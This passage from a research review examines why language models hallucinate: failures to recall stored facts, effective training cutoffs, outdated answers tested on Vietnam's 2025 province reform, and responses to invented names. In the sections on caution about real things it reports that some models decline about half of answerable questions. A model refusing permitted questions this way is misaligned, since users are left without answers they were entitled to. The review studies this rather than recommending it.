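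The researchers asked models 2,000 factual questions, sampled up to 100 answers to each, and measured how often at least one of a given number of answers was right. Thinking improved this measure for every model and both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. A model can therefore fail to produce a fact in 100 attempts without thinking and still produce it with thinking, so repeated failure does not prove that the fact is missing. One correct answer in 100 could be a lucky guess, but the chance that a single answer was right also increased with thinking.

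Gekhman and colleagues separated the effect of extra computation from the effect of what the model writes by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions, which uses simple question templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. One copy of the sentence helped less than many copies, so the improvement did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

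In one case, when answering without thinking, the model gave 2019 as the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. It gave the correct year, 2018, both with real thinking and with the long filler. The error looked like a confabulation caused by a missing fact, but the model needed no new information to answer correctly.

The filler never matched real thinking over the whole range of attempts, so the content of the thinking mattered too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the prompt with thinking off. This improved the results more than filler of similar length did. For example, with thinking off, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal, but it succeeded when the prompt included its own list of earlier kings.

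False facts in a model's thinking can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in the thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all of those facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this difference could arise because hard questions lead to both false intermediate facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question. A line fitted to the results had a slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean that false facts made no difference. This suggests a smaller effect than the overall percentages do, and even that is not conclusive, because random error in the success rates can also flatten the line.

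How much a model recalls also depends on how it has learned to reason. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia questions and Google searches, with and without an instruction to think step by step. They found that the models did not, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning could improve this reasoning. A fact that seems missing under one prompt or training method may therefore be recalled under another.

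### Knowing the facts and still choosing wrongly

A model can recall each relevant fact separately and still give a wrong answer when it has to use them together. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with a set of questions called TrapQA. One part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a detail that rules one out, and the model has to choose between the two names. Two separate questions test whether the model knows the facts needed to apply that detail.

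Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low thinking setting, chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time. In 61% of these errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across all models and settings, the share of errors with both answered correctly ranged from 36% to 80%, and the share with both answered wrong was at most 5.5%. Missing facts therefore cannot explain most of these errors in several of the models. More thinking cut Claude's error rate to 6.2% and also helped DeepSeek V3.2, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with it.

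When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, there were no errors in six of the eight combinations of model and setting, and the worst error rate was 3.4%. The profiles helped even though the models had often known the decisive facts, so supplied text can make a stored fact easier to use as well as fill a gap. This weakens the common argument that a fact was missing if supplying it improves accuracy, including in the studies that gave models a Wikipedia passage.

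Hu and colleagues suggest that the models follow a more frequent association instead of the detail in the question. In their example, a model has to choose whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi fits the description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. It might choose Einstein because training text so often connects him with the theory. This resembles the overshadowing in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

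However, Hu and colleagues could not count the associations in the commercial models' training data. They tested a simpler version of the idea, that models tend to choose the more famous scientist, using a fame score based on Wikipedia page views, page length and links. They found the opposite: all the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The researchers therefore propose that the competing association is more specific, such as a scientist's link to a particular award or university. The behaviour they observed is consistent with this explanation, which remains untested.

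These errors are also hard to detect by checking whether a model's answers vary, because a model can consistently give a wrong answer even when it has stored the facts needed for the right one. On questions where Llama-3.1-8B had stored both facts, Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy, which measures this variation, scored 0.518 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance.

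*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) also separates errors caused by a lack of knowledge from errors that occur despite it. Its experiments tested three models in four settings that lead models to answer wrongly even though they know the fact. They covered only the two extremes of knowledge, leaving out facts that a model knows partly. WikiProfile includes such facts but scores each question as pass or fail, so a model that answers correctly four times out of eight fails, while one with five correct answers passes.

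### Deciding the cause before testing the model

In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead assign each of their benchmark's 9,448 test items to one cause of error before any model answers it: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning or failure to follow instructions. They scored 24 models from 0 to 100 on each task and subtracted each score from 100 to get a "hallucination rate".

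For all 24 models, the rate was higher for wrong knowledge than for missing knowledge. GPT-5.2's rates were 17.8% for wrong knowledge and 5.6% for missing knowledge, and Claude Opus 4.5's were 13.8% and 6.4%. The two categories contain different questions, so these results do not show that gaps cause fewer errors. About two-fifths of the items for missing knowledge concern specialist subjects and come largely from existing tests, including science exam questions that many models can probably answer. Other items concern invented or private things, where a model can do well only by recognising that it does not know. A low rate for missing knowledge could therefore mean that the model had the knowledge, or that it lacked it and handled the gap well.

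WikiProfile tests each model before assigning a cause. It can label the same fact an encoding failure in Gemma 3 1B and direct recall in Gemini 3 Pro, whereas PRISM would give the fact the same label for both models.

The "wrong knowledge" category also combines several causes. Wu and colleagues first define it as incorrect or outdated information in the model's parameters. Their more detailed definition includes errors in updating and retrieving knowledge, so a recall failure can count as wrong knowledge even when the model has stored the right fact. The category also covers confusion between people or things with the same name.

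Errors caused by changes over time can fall into both categories. If a model names a club's former coach, the error fits "wrong knowledge" because the stored name is outdated. But PRISM places questions about recent events, based on news and research from March to November 2025, under missing knowledge. A question about a coach appointed in that period could fit either label, because the model has stored the old name and lacks the new one.

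## Outdated answers, and where a model's knowledge really ends

A model that names a club's former coach when asked for the current one may never have learned who replaced him, or it may have learned both names and produced the older one. Telling which happened requires knowing how recent the model's training text on that subject is. The reported cutoff is a poor guide because it usually gives the date of the newest text, and most of the text may be much older.

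### Measuring the effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated effective cutoffs by testing which dated version of a document a model predicts best. They took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and collected one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then computed the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version:

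perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower it. If a model learned mainly from 2019 copies of an article, its perplexity should be lower on the 2019 version, which names the old coach, than on the 2023 version, which names the new one. The researchers averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

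Three families of models trained on the Pile had their lowest perplexity on articles from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on articles from mid-2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training corpora for text similar to the articles and matched each document to the version it most resembled. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text they found in RedPajama's corpus came from versions older than 2023. Most of it came from web crawls, which collect whatever is online, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. A crawl from 2023 can contain versions from 2016. The developers of another model, FalconRW, had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies elsewhere still gave the model an effective cutoff of around January 2020.

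Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Old versions of an article can therefore appear many times, while the official copy usually appears once. The Pile includes its Wikipedia copy three times, which avoids this problem. In a version of Pythia trained on the Pile without duplicates, the lowest point was less sharp and came earlier. Removing duplicates can therefore make a model's knowledge older if it removes the extra copies of the newest text but leaves near-copies of older text.

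Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an article's wording, and much of that wording has nothing to do with the facts that changed. A model whose perplexity is lowest on text from mid-2019 may still know later facts. Cheng and colleagues also note that perplexity often stays near its lowest over a broad span of dates, so the estimate is better read as a range.

The effective cutoff also depends on the kind of text. The researchers repeated the test with *New York Times* articles, using models whose web data ended in 2020. Perplexity began to rise in early 2020, as expected from the reported dates, because a news article has no older versions that could push the effective cutoff back. The same model can therefore be up to date on a one-time event but years out of date on who holds a particular office.

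### Several cutoffs in one model

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial developers do not provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025. They chose questions that people could not reliably have answered before the events were in the news, such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Each model was allowed to answer "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which a model's average score changed abruptly.

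| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected breaks | Average score before first break | Refusals after last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| GPT-4o (Aug 2024 version) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 1.46 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | Sept 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |
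| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Jan 2024 | 0.36 | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model like this was first trained on data up to early 2023 and later on a smaller amount of newer text. If so, the declared cutoff of January 2025 is accurate, but the training data is thinner for nearly two years before it.

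This reading of the earlier break may be wrong. At least 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a break in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder from that point, or the models may share a source of text that has less material from then on.

Refusals also affect the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of questions before February 2023 and 46.8% between the two breaks. If each refusal scored 0, its average on the questions it answered was about 1.75 in both periods, so its overall score fell because it answered fewer questions. The model may have learned less about later events and declined questions it was likely to get wrong, or post-training may have made it more cautious about recent dates. Refusals explain much less of the drop for gpt-oss-120b. By the same calculation, its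 average on answered questions fell from about 0.77 to 0.28, and it still answered about two thirds of the questions after the break.

A high refusal rate can also hide what a model knows. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model replied that there was no public record of such a meeting, in line with its declared cutoff of October 2023. When they added an instruction stating that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Officials did not announce that date until 8 November, which suggests that the training data extended past the declared cutoff. But in October newspapers had already discussed a possible visit, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have guessed the date.

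Paleka and colleagues also point out that a developer's cutoff date may cover only pretraining, so text collected later for post-training can contain newer facts. So can the instructions that a company adds to every conversation. The reported instructions for Anthropic's Claude app stated that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. For researchers who need events that a model cannot have learned about, Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the declared cutoff. The only firm limit is the model's release date, and that holds only if nobody updates the instructions afterwards.

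Asking a model when its knowledge ends may not give the right date either. Pęzik and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before the break in its scores.

### Missing, or present but not preferred

When a model's effective cutoff is earlier than its reported one, the newer facts may be absent from the model or merely outweighed by older ones. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) argued that many are outweighed. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and compared models' answers with the correct answers for each year. Llama 2 had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019.

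The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022. They chose questions that the model had sometimes answered correctly when the prompt included the year, so that training would change which answer it gave without teaching it many new facts. The test questions came from other Wikipedia pages and did not mention a year. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on the 2022 answers by up to 62% relative to the original model.

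Fine-tuning on one set of questions could hardly have supplied the answers to another, so Llama 2 must already have stored many of the newer facts. Practice with the format might explain part of the gain, but the researchers could also shift the model toward older answers. When they fine-tuned it on answers for 2010, its score for that year rose to 2.8 times the original. The models tuned to 2021 scored better on their target year than those tuned to 2022 did on theirs. The training data covered only part of 2022, so some of the newest facts were probably missing.

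Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to separate the two cases one fact at a time. They define parametric temporal conflict as a case that meets two conditions:

- When the question has no date, the model gives the older answer a higher probability than the newer one.
- When the question includes a date from the newer answer's period, the model gives the newer answer the higher probability.

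The comparison uses average log-probabilities per token, so that long names are not at a disadvantage. A filter then removes facts the model seems not to have learned. It keeps a fact only if the newer answer has an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a probability of about 5% per token) when the question includes the date.

The researchers applied this definition to four base models, using 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chair or head coach recorded in Wikidata between 2010 and 2024. The last two columns give the share of conflicts in which the newer name ranked above the older one after the researchers added either a short date at the start of the question or an instruction to give the most up-to-date fact.

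| Model | Changes kept by the filter | Conflicts among those kept | Resolved by a date | Resolved by the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78.2% | 27.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 80.5% | 19.3% |

Both conflict and missing knowledge therefore occur, and by this measure missing knowledge is much more common. The filter classed 34% to 72% of the changes as unknown, depending on the model. The share also depends heavily on the threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranges from 19% at a threshold of −4 to 54% at −2.

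Conflict also accounts for few of the cases in which a model favoured the older name. All four models favoured it for 53% to 54% of the changes, close to the 50% expected by chance. Adding the date reversed this preference in only about one in seven cases for Llama-3.1-8B and fewer than one in 20 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

The date prompt succeeded in 61% to 81% of cases, partly because of how the cases were selected. A case counts as a conflict only if the model already favors the newer name when the question begins with "As of" and a date. The separate test used the same kind of date with "In" instead of "As of". The result therefore mainly shows that the effect often, but not always, survives a change of wording.

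The "newer" name is also not always the current one. One accepted record covers the change of French president from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012. If a question asks who the head of state is without giving a date, both names are outdated. A preference for Sarkozy would count towards a conflict, but it would not show that the model had failed to use its latest information.

Hossain and colleagues could also reverse many of the preferences by changing the models' internal activations. But when the models wrote answers freely, no method consistently produced the newer name, because base models often continued with a definition or other text that was not a name. The researchers have not finished checking a sample of the records by hand. Their results are good evidence that some base models store both names, but a weak basis for estimating how often chatbots give outdated answers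 for this reason.

### A country redraws its map

Evidence from finished chatbots comes from a test based on a single event that changed thousands of facts. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) turned the official conversion table into 7,995 test items. The change has an exact date, and the table leaves little room for dispute about the right answers.

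One item gives the address "No. 35, hamlet 11, Bình Mỹ commune, Bắc Tân Uyên district, Bình Dương province". The house number and hamlet are invented, but the commune, district and province are real. The address is now in Bình Cơ ward, Ho Chi Minh City. A model can get the province-level part right using only the fact that Bình Dương became part of Ho Chi Minh City, but to name the ward it needs information about what happened to one small commune.

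The main test asks only which province a place belongs to. Each question comes in three versions:

- The plain version has no reference to time.
- The dated version begins with "As of" and a month after the reform.
- The reform version begins with "After the 2025 reorganisation of administrative units".

For the address in Bình Mỹ, "Bình Dương" would be the outdated answer and "Ho Chi Minh City" the correct one. To judge whether a model knows the reform, Phan and Nguyen use only places whose old province was absorbed into one with a different name. A model passes if at least half of its answers to the reform version for these places give only the new province. Of 67 models, 20 passed. The true number may be higher, because three other runs had too many empty answers to be included.

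Most of these 20 models did not use what they had learned about the reform when the question was plain. Fourteen gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers and only the old province in 14% to 100%. Six of the 20 gave only the new province every time when the question included a date, and eight did when it mentioned the reform. A tester who asked plain questions would wrongly conclude that most of these models had never learned about the reform, and one who mentioned the reform would overestimate how often users get a current answer.

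Six models did better on plain questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province about half the time, and Grok-4.7 did so 41% of the time. Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B reached 55%, but its prompt template includes the current date. When Phan and Nguyen removed the date, its score fell to 9%.

The rate of old-only answers varied widely partly because some models gave both names. Claude Fable 5.1 mentioned the new province in 86% of its answers but almost never gave it alone. In 70% of its answers, it named the old province and then explained the change. A person reading such an answer would learn about the change, but a program that takes the first name would record an outdated address.

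### Ruling out other explanations

A model might give the old province because it copies "Bình Dương" from the question. To test this, Phan and Nguyen left the province out of the question and asked only about places that the commune and district names identify uniquely. With plain questions, 19 of the 20 models still named the new province alone no more than 11% of the time, so copying cannot explain most of the old answers.

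A question that mentions a merger might also lead a model to guess. The places whose province kept its name serve as controls, because a date or a mention of the reform should not change the answer about them. For GPT-6, the DeepSeek models and most of the Claude models that knew the reform, adding either one changed accuracy on these places by at most three percentage points. For Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, it lowered accuracy by 18 to 21 points, because the models wrongly put these places in a neighbouring province.

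Among the models that failed the knowledge test, MiniMax-M3 never named the correct new province when asked plain questions, but it scored below 10% when the question gave only a date and 43% when it mentioned the reform. Mentioning the reform may have prompted the model to guess a plausible merger. A date does not reveal that anything changed, so it is a fairer test of what a model has stored. The 43% is also close to the 50% needed to pass, so a model near the threshold could owe part of its score to guessing.

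Another possibility is that the models took the question to be about the past, since someone who asks about a commune in an abolished district might want to know which province it belonged to when that district existed. Phan and Nguyen therefore asked about wards by their current names, choosing names that had also existed before the reform. With these questions, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of their answers, so the outdated address seems to explain much of their earlier behaviour. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names, and Claude Haiku 5.5 for 49%.

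Missing knowledge produces the same answers. Seven small models with no knowledge of the reform correctly answered at most 1% of questions about changed communes in merged provinces, and 88% to 95% of their answers were from before the reform. Where nothing had changed, they got 73% to 91% right. For the Bình Mỹ address, a small model that has never learned of the merger and GPT-6, which has, could both reply "Bình Dương", and only the dated question would tell them apart.

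A model can have learned about the reform without learning its details. When the question mentioned the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct new ward for 65% of the renamed wards tested, and GPT-6 for 40%. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer did so for at most 4%, although they could give the new province for 68% to 84% of absorbed places. An answer about the full address can therefore involve one fact that the model has stored but fails to use and another that it never learned.

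Phan and Nguyen did not examine the models' training data, so they cannot say why the models mostly answer with the old map. They suggest that more text describes the old map, and they point to the effective cutoffs that Cheng and colleagues measured. This explanation is plausible, since Vietnamese texts had used the old provinces for years and the new ones for only a few months before many of these models' cutoffs. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that a common fact can displace a rarer one.

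### Where the date goes

Many chatbots receive the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The date is not always enough to make a model use its latest information. Phan and Nguyen tested this on 12 models that had information about the reform, with thinking turned off. They added "Today is" and a date after the reform to the system prompt, then asked about 80 places from absorbed provinces without naming the province. Ten of the models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers.

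Putting the date in the question worked better. When the question began with "As of" and the month, GPT-6's share of old-only answers was 74 percentage points lower than when the date was in its system prompt. The share also fell for the other seven models compared, although one model's drop was too small to be conclusive. Most models were still far from reliable. Old-only answers made up 1% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers and between 10% and 86% of every other model's.

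Both the wording and the position mattered. The "Today is" sentence helped six of the eight models when the researchers moved it from the system prompt to the question. Moving the "As of" wording into the system prompt helped only three and made GPT-5.6-Terra worse. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt indicates to a model when the conversation takes place, while a date in the question specifies which period the answer should cover.

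Starting the question with "As of" and a date was much more effective with thinking on, and seven of eight models then never gave the old answer alone. But thinking did not solve the problem by itself. Without a date, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province for 51% of old addresses with thinking off and 9% with thinking on, when it often gave both names, the old one first.

Access to the current date did not help much either. The researchers offered six models a tool that returns the date, with thinking off and without telling them to use it. Five never used it. GPT-6-Luna used it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time. These models already had the new map in their parameters, but that and access to the date were not enough to produce a current answer.

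The researchers planned the comparison between plain, dated and reform questions in advance but added the tests of date placement later. Each result comes from a single run on a small set of places. When they repeated some of the main questions three times, overall rates varied by up to 10 points, and in one test Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same grade all three times on only 56% of the questions. Readers can rely on large differences, such as GPT-6's 74 points, but not on small differences between models.

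The questions also cover only one reform, in one language. People rarely begin with "As of" when they type an old address into a chatbot, so a service that handles addresses would have to add the date itself. It would also have to check places that had not changed, because adding the date led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to give new locations for some of them.

### Health advice and software

Outdated answers can do more harm when people act on them. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether manufacturing workers with blood lead levels of 15 µg/dL needed intervention. The model's answer relied on older, less protective US workplace standards. It did not mention that the European Union had made 15 µg/dL its limit in February 2024, or that the information might be out of date. Their benchmark puts the last break in the model's knowledge at September 2023, so the model had probably never learned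 about the new limit. This single conversation does not show how often such errors occur.

Models sometimes give outdated answers even when they can recognise the current ones. Phan and Nguyen cite evolveQA, a 2025 benchmark of 922 questions based on updates from the World Health Organization and the cloud computing services AWS and Azure. Models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write it themselves. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising an answer and producing it. A multiple-choice test of medical or technical knowledge can therefore make a model look more up to date than it is in conversation.

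Programming has a similar problem, because old code stays online after developers rename or withdraw the parts it depends on. For example, a program may no longer run if it imports one of the retired packages that Ravichander and colleagues traced to training corpora.

Models don't necessarily recall older facts better than newer ones. Llama 2's answers matched 2019 best, and without fine-tuning it did poorly on answers for 2010. If models recall whichever version appears in more text, the outcome should depend on how long the new version had been in circulation before the cutoff. People had little time to write about Vietnam's new provinces before the models' cutoffs, so models would be more likely to recall the old names. A medical guideline that replaced another ten years before the cutoff may appear on far more pages than the old one, in which case a model should recall the current guideline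 well and the old one poorly.

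## Questions about things the model cannot have seen

After Vietnam merged its provinces, models that had not learned of the change could still answer with the old provinces. But when a question is about something entirely new, a model has no earlier answer to repeat. It can respond that it lacks the information, deny that the thing exists, or answer anyway.

### Three kinds of novelty

Any substantive answer to a question about something that doesn't exist, such as the coach of a made-up football club, must be invented. This isn't necessarily true of the other two kinds of novelty, events after the cutoff and private facts.

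A model can correctly answer a question about an event after its cutoff even if its training text contains no report of the event. Organisers announce the host of a World Cup years ahead, and general knowledge is enough to answer some questions about the news. Pęzik and colleagues rejected questions of both kinds when they built their benchmark. Some of a model's training text may also be newer than its reported cutoff.

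Private facts are harder to control because outsiders rarely know whether they have leaked. DeepSeek-V3 got a birthday wrong when Kalai and colleagues asked for it, but the date might still have been on a web page in its training data. A guess could also have been right by chance.

### Making up names and checking them

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on things that do not exist. They took real names from 17 sources, broke them into parts and recombined the parts into 62,411 new names. Of these, 36,901 are terms, most of them medical. To make a term, a program joins pieces of real words into new words and uses them to replace about half the words in an existing term. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The other names are for particular events, works and places. For these, the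 program joins a common pattern to a rarer phrase from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner".

The researchers then searched Dolma, a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, for each name in four capitalisation styles, and discarded any that appeared. Two fluent English speakers rated the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones, although the invented events, works and places seemed less specific.

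A search for exact strings cannot prove that something does not exist. "Ava Tropical depression", one of the names in the set, would pass as nonexistent even if the corpus mentioned a Tropical Depression Ava. The corpus also ends in 2023, so the search misses anything newer. Some terms also make sense from their parts. A doctor might take "levamisole dermatitis" to mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, but Jung and Gonen would count a model's answer to that effect as a hallucination, as they do any information about a name. These problems may inflate the rates somewhat, but they do not explain the large differences between models that received the same names.

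### Asking whether something exists and asking what it means

Some of the prompts ask whether the thing exists. Others assume it does and ask what it means, when it originated or where it took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments agreed with those of human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that did not abstain.

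Six models answered questions about the full set. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, 7.3%, followed by Qwen 2.5 7B with 9.1%. The rate was 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Across the six models, it was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% for questions about what the name meant.

Jung and Gonen tested 15 more models on smaller subsets. The table gives hallucination rates for some of the 21 models on two subsets of about 1,000 names each.

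| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Events, works and places: does it exist? | Events, works and places: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 29.3% | 28.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
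| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |

GPT-OSS 20B almost always denied that invented terms existed, yet it explained the meaning of more than half of them. This suggests that a model can treat a name as unfamiliar and still answer a question that presumes the thing is real. However, a model that answered "no" to every question about existence would score perfectly on invented terms, so a low rate of accepting them means little unless the model also recognises real things.

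Asking a question that presumes a term is real does not always lead to more invention. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly accepted 14% of the terms as real but gave a date of origin for only 1%. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates and places limit what can count as an answer, whereas almost any plausible text can serve as a definition.

Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, rates generally fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Specialist training also had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical model, had a rate of 47% on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general Gemma model of the same size. SaulLM, a legal model, had a rate of 90% on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for a general Mistral model.

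The rates also leave out some fabricated claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model abstained and found false claims about related things in 11 of them.

Invented answers can contain a lot of convincing detail. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with questions about impossible or nonexistent things in programming. The models invented version numbers, quotations from vendor manuals and troubleshooting tables. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates expressed some doubt in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models.

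Models also make up names that the user never mentioned. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes a study by Spracklen and colleagues, who had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 generate code 576,000 times. The rate of invented software packages averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from just one model each. If the models had mostly copied these names from the same web pages, they would probably have shared more of them. But Ravichander and colleagues found many unlisted package names in training corpora, so some invented names have a source there and others may not.

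### Caution about real things

A model can avoid inventing answers by declining almost every question, so Jung and Gonen also asked about common real concepts. Most models declined much more often on invented names than on real ones, but those that declined most on invented names also tended to decline more on real ones. Part of Llama 3.1 8B's good result may therefore come from a general tendency to decline.

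*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test about real people, places and other subjects, shows both the benefit and the drawback of this caution. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a description that matched the subject 38.8% of the time. Llama declined about 31% of the questions and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma declined about 3% and hallucinated on 58.7%. The two models appear to have a similar amount of knowledge, so the difference in their errors comes mainly from how readily they answer. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which makes them less useful to someone who wants an answer.

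### Can invented names stand in for rare ones?

Jung and Gonen argue that models' responses to invented names can serve as a proxy for their responses to rare real names, which are harder to test because reliable answers are scarce. They compared how often models abstained across 64 combinations of eight models, four question types and two sets of names. Rare names had at most 15 matches in the Dolma corpus, and common names had at least 500. Abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.755 with those for rare names and at 0.322 with those for common names.

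General caution alone should have produced a high correlation with common names too, but it did not. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typing error. With common names, they more often accepted that the thing existed but said it had no particular date or place. These results are good evidence that models respond similarly to rare and invented names.

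However, a correlation does not show that the rates are equal. If models always abstained twice as often on invented names as on rare ones, the correlation would be perfect. The 64 settings also reuse the same eight models, so they are not 64 independent tests.

The comparison also cannot show that the two kinds of error have the same cause. A model may have learned something about a rare name. Ye and colleagues' tests suggested that models learn some facts from a single mention, and Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had stored most of the rare Wikipedia facts they tested. A wrong answer about a rare disease could therefore come from a coverage gap, a recall failure or confusion with a similar disease. Recall failure cannot explain an answer about "entermolecule chemistry", because the term is invented and there are no facts about it to recall.

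Another difference is that abstaining is always appropriate when the thing does not exist, but may withhold a correct answer when the question is about a rare disease. Invented names are therefore useful for measuring how readily a model answers when it has no information, but they cannot be used to measure what share of its errors about rare subjects is due to missing information.

### Events and products after the cutoff

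Researchers who test models on recent events first have to establish that the models could not have learned the answers. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models on 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, all after the cutoffs it used for the models. The prompt told the models to abstain if they did not know. The models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of these questions correctly. Five of them scored between 41% and 78% on 1,825 questions about events before their cutoffs.

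The few correct answers about later events do not prove that newer text had leaked into the training data, because, as Lai and Huang note, the date of an event can differ from the date of the fact in question. For example, a question about a 2025 election might ask which party a politician belongs to, when the politician joined that party decades earlier.

A simpler check is to ask the model whether it has information about an event. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o-mini about 20 events and kept only the eight for which it reported no reliable knowledge. Such reports may be wrong, as gpt-oss-120b's was about its cutoff.

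In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) instead looked for leaks by grading models' answers. They wrote 300 questions about Minecraft, a video game whose developers regularly add new items, using wiki pages created after 31 March 2025. They tested 27 models, 13 of them with thinking both on and off. Without documents to consult, GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%. Its published cutoff is earlier than all the pages, so the researchers attribute its score to guesses based on older rules of the game. No model with an unpublished cutoff scored higher, which makes a large leak unlikely, although a model could have seen a few of the pages without its score standing out.

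Only 17.1% of the responses were admissions that the model lacked the information. Another 32.4% were denials that the item or feature existed, and roughly half were attempts to answer. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour gives a horse, Llama 3.3 70B answered eight. The correct number is four.

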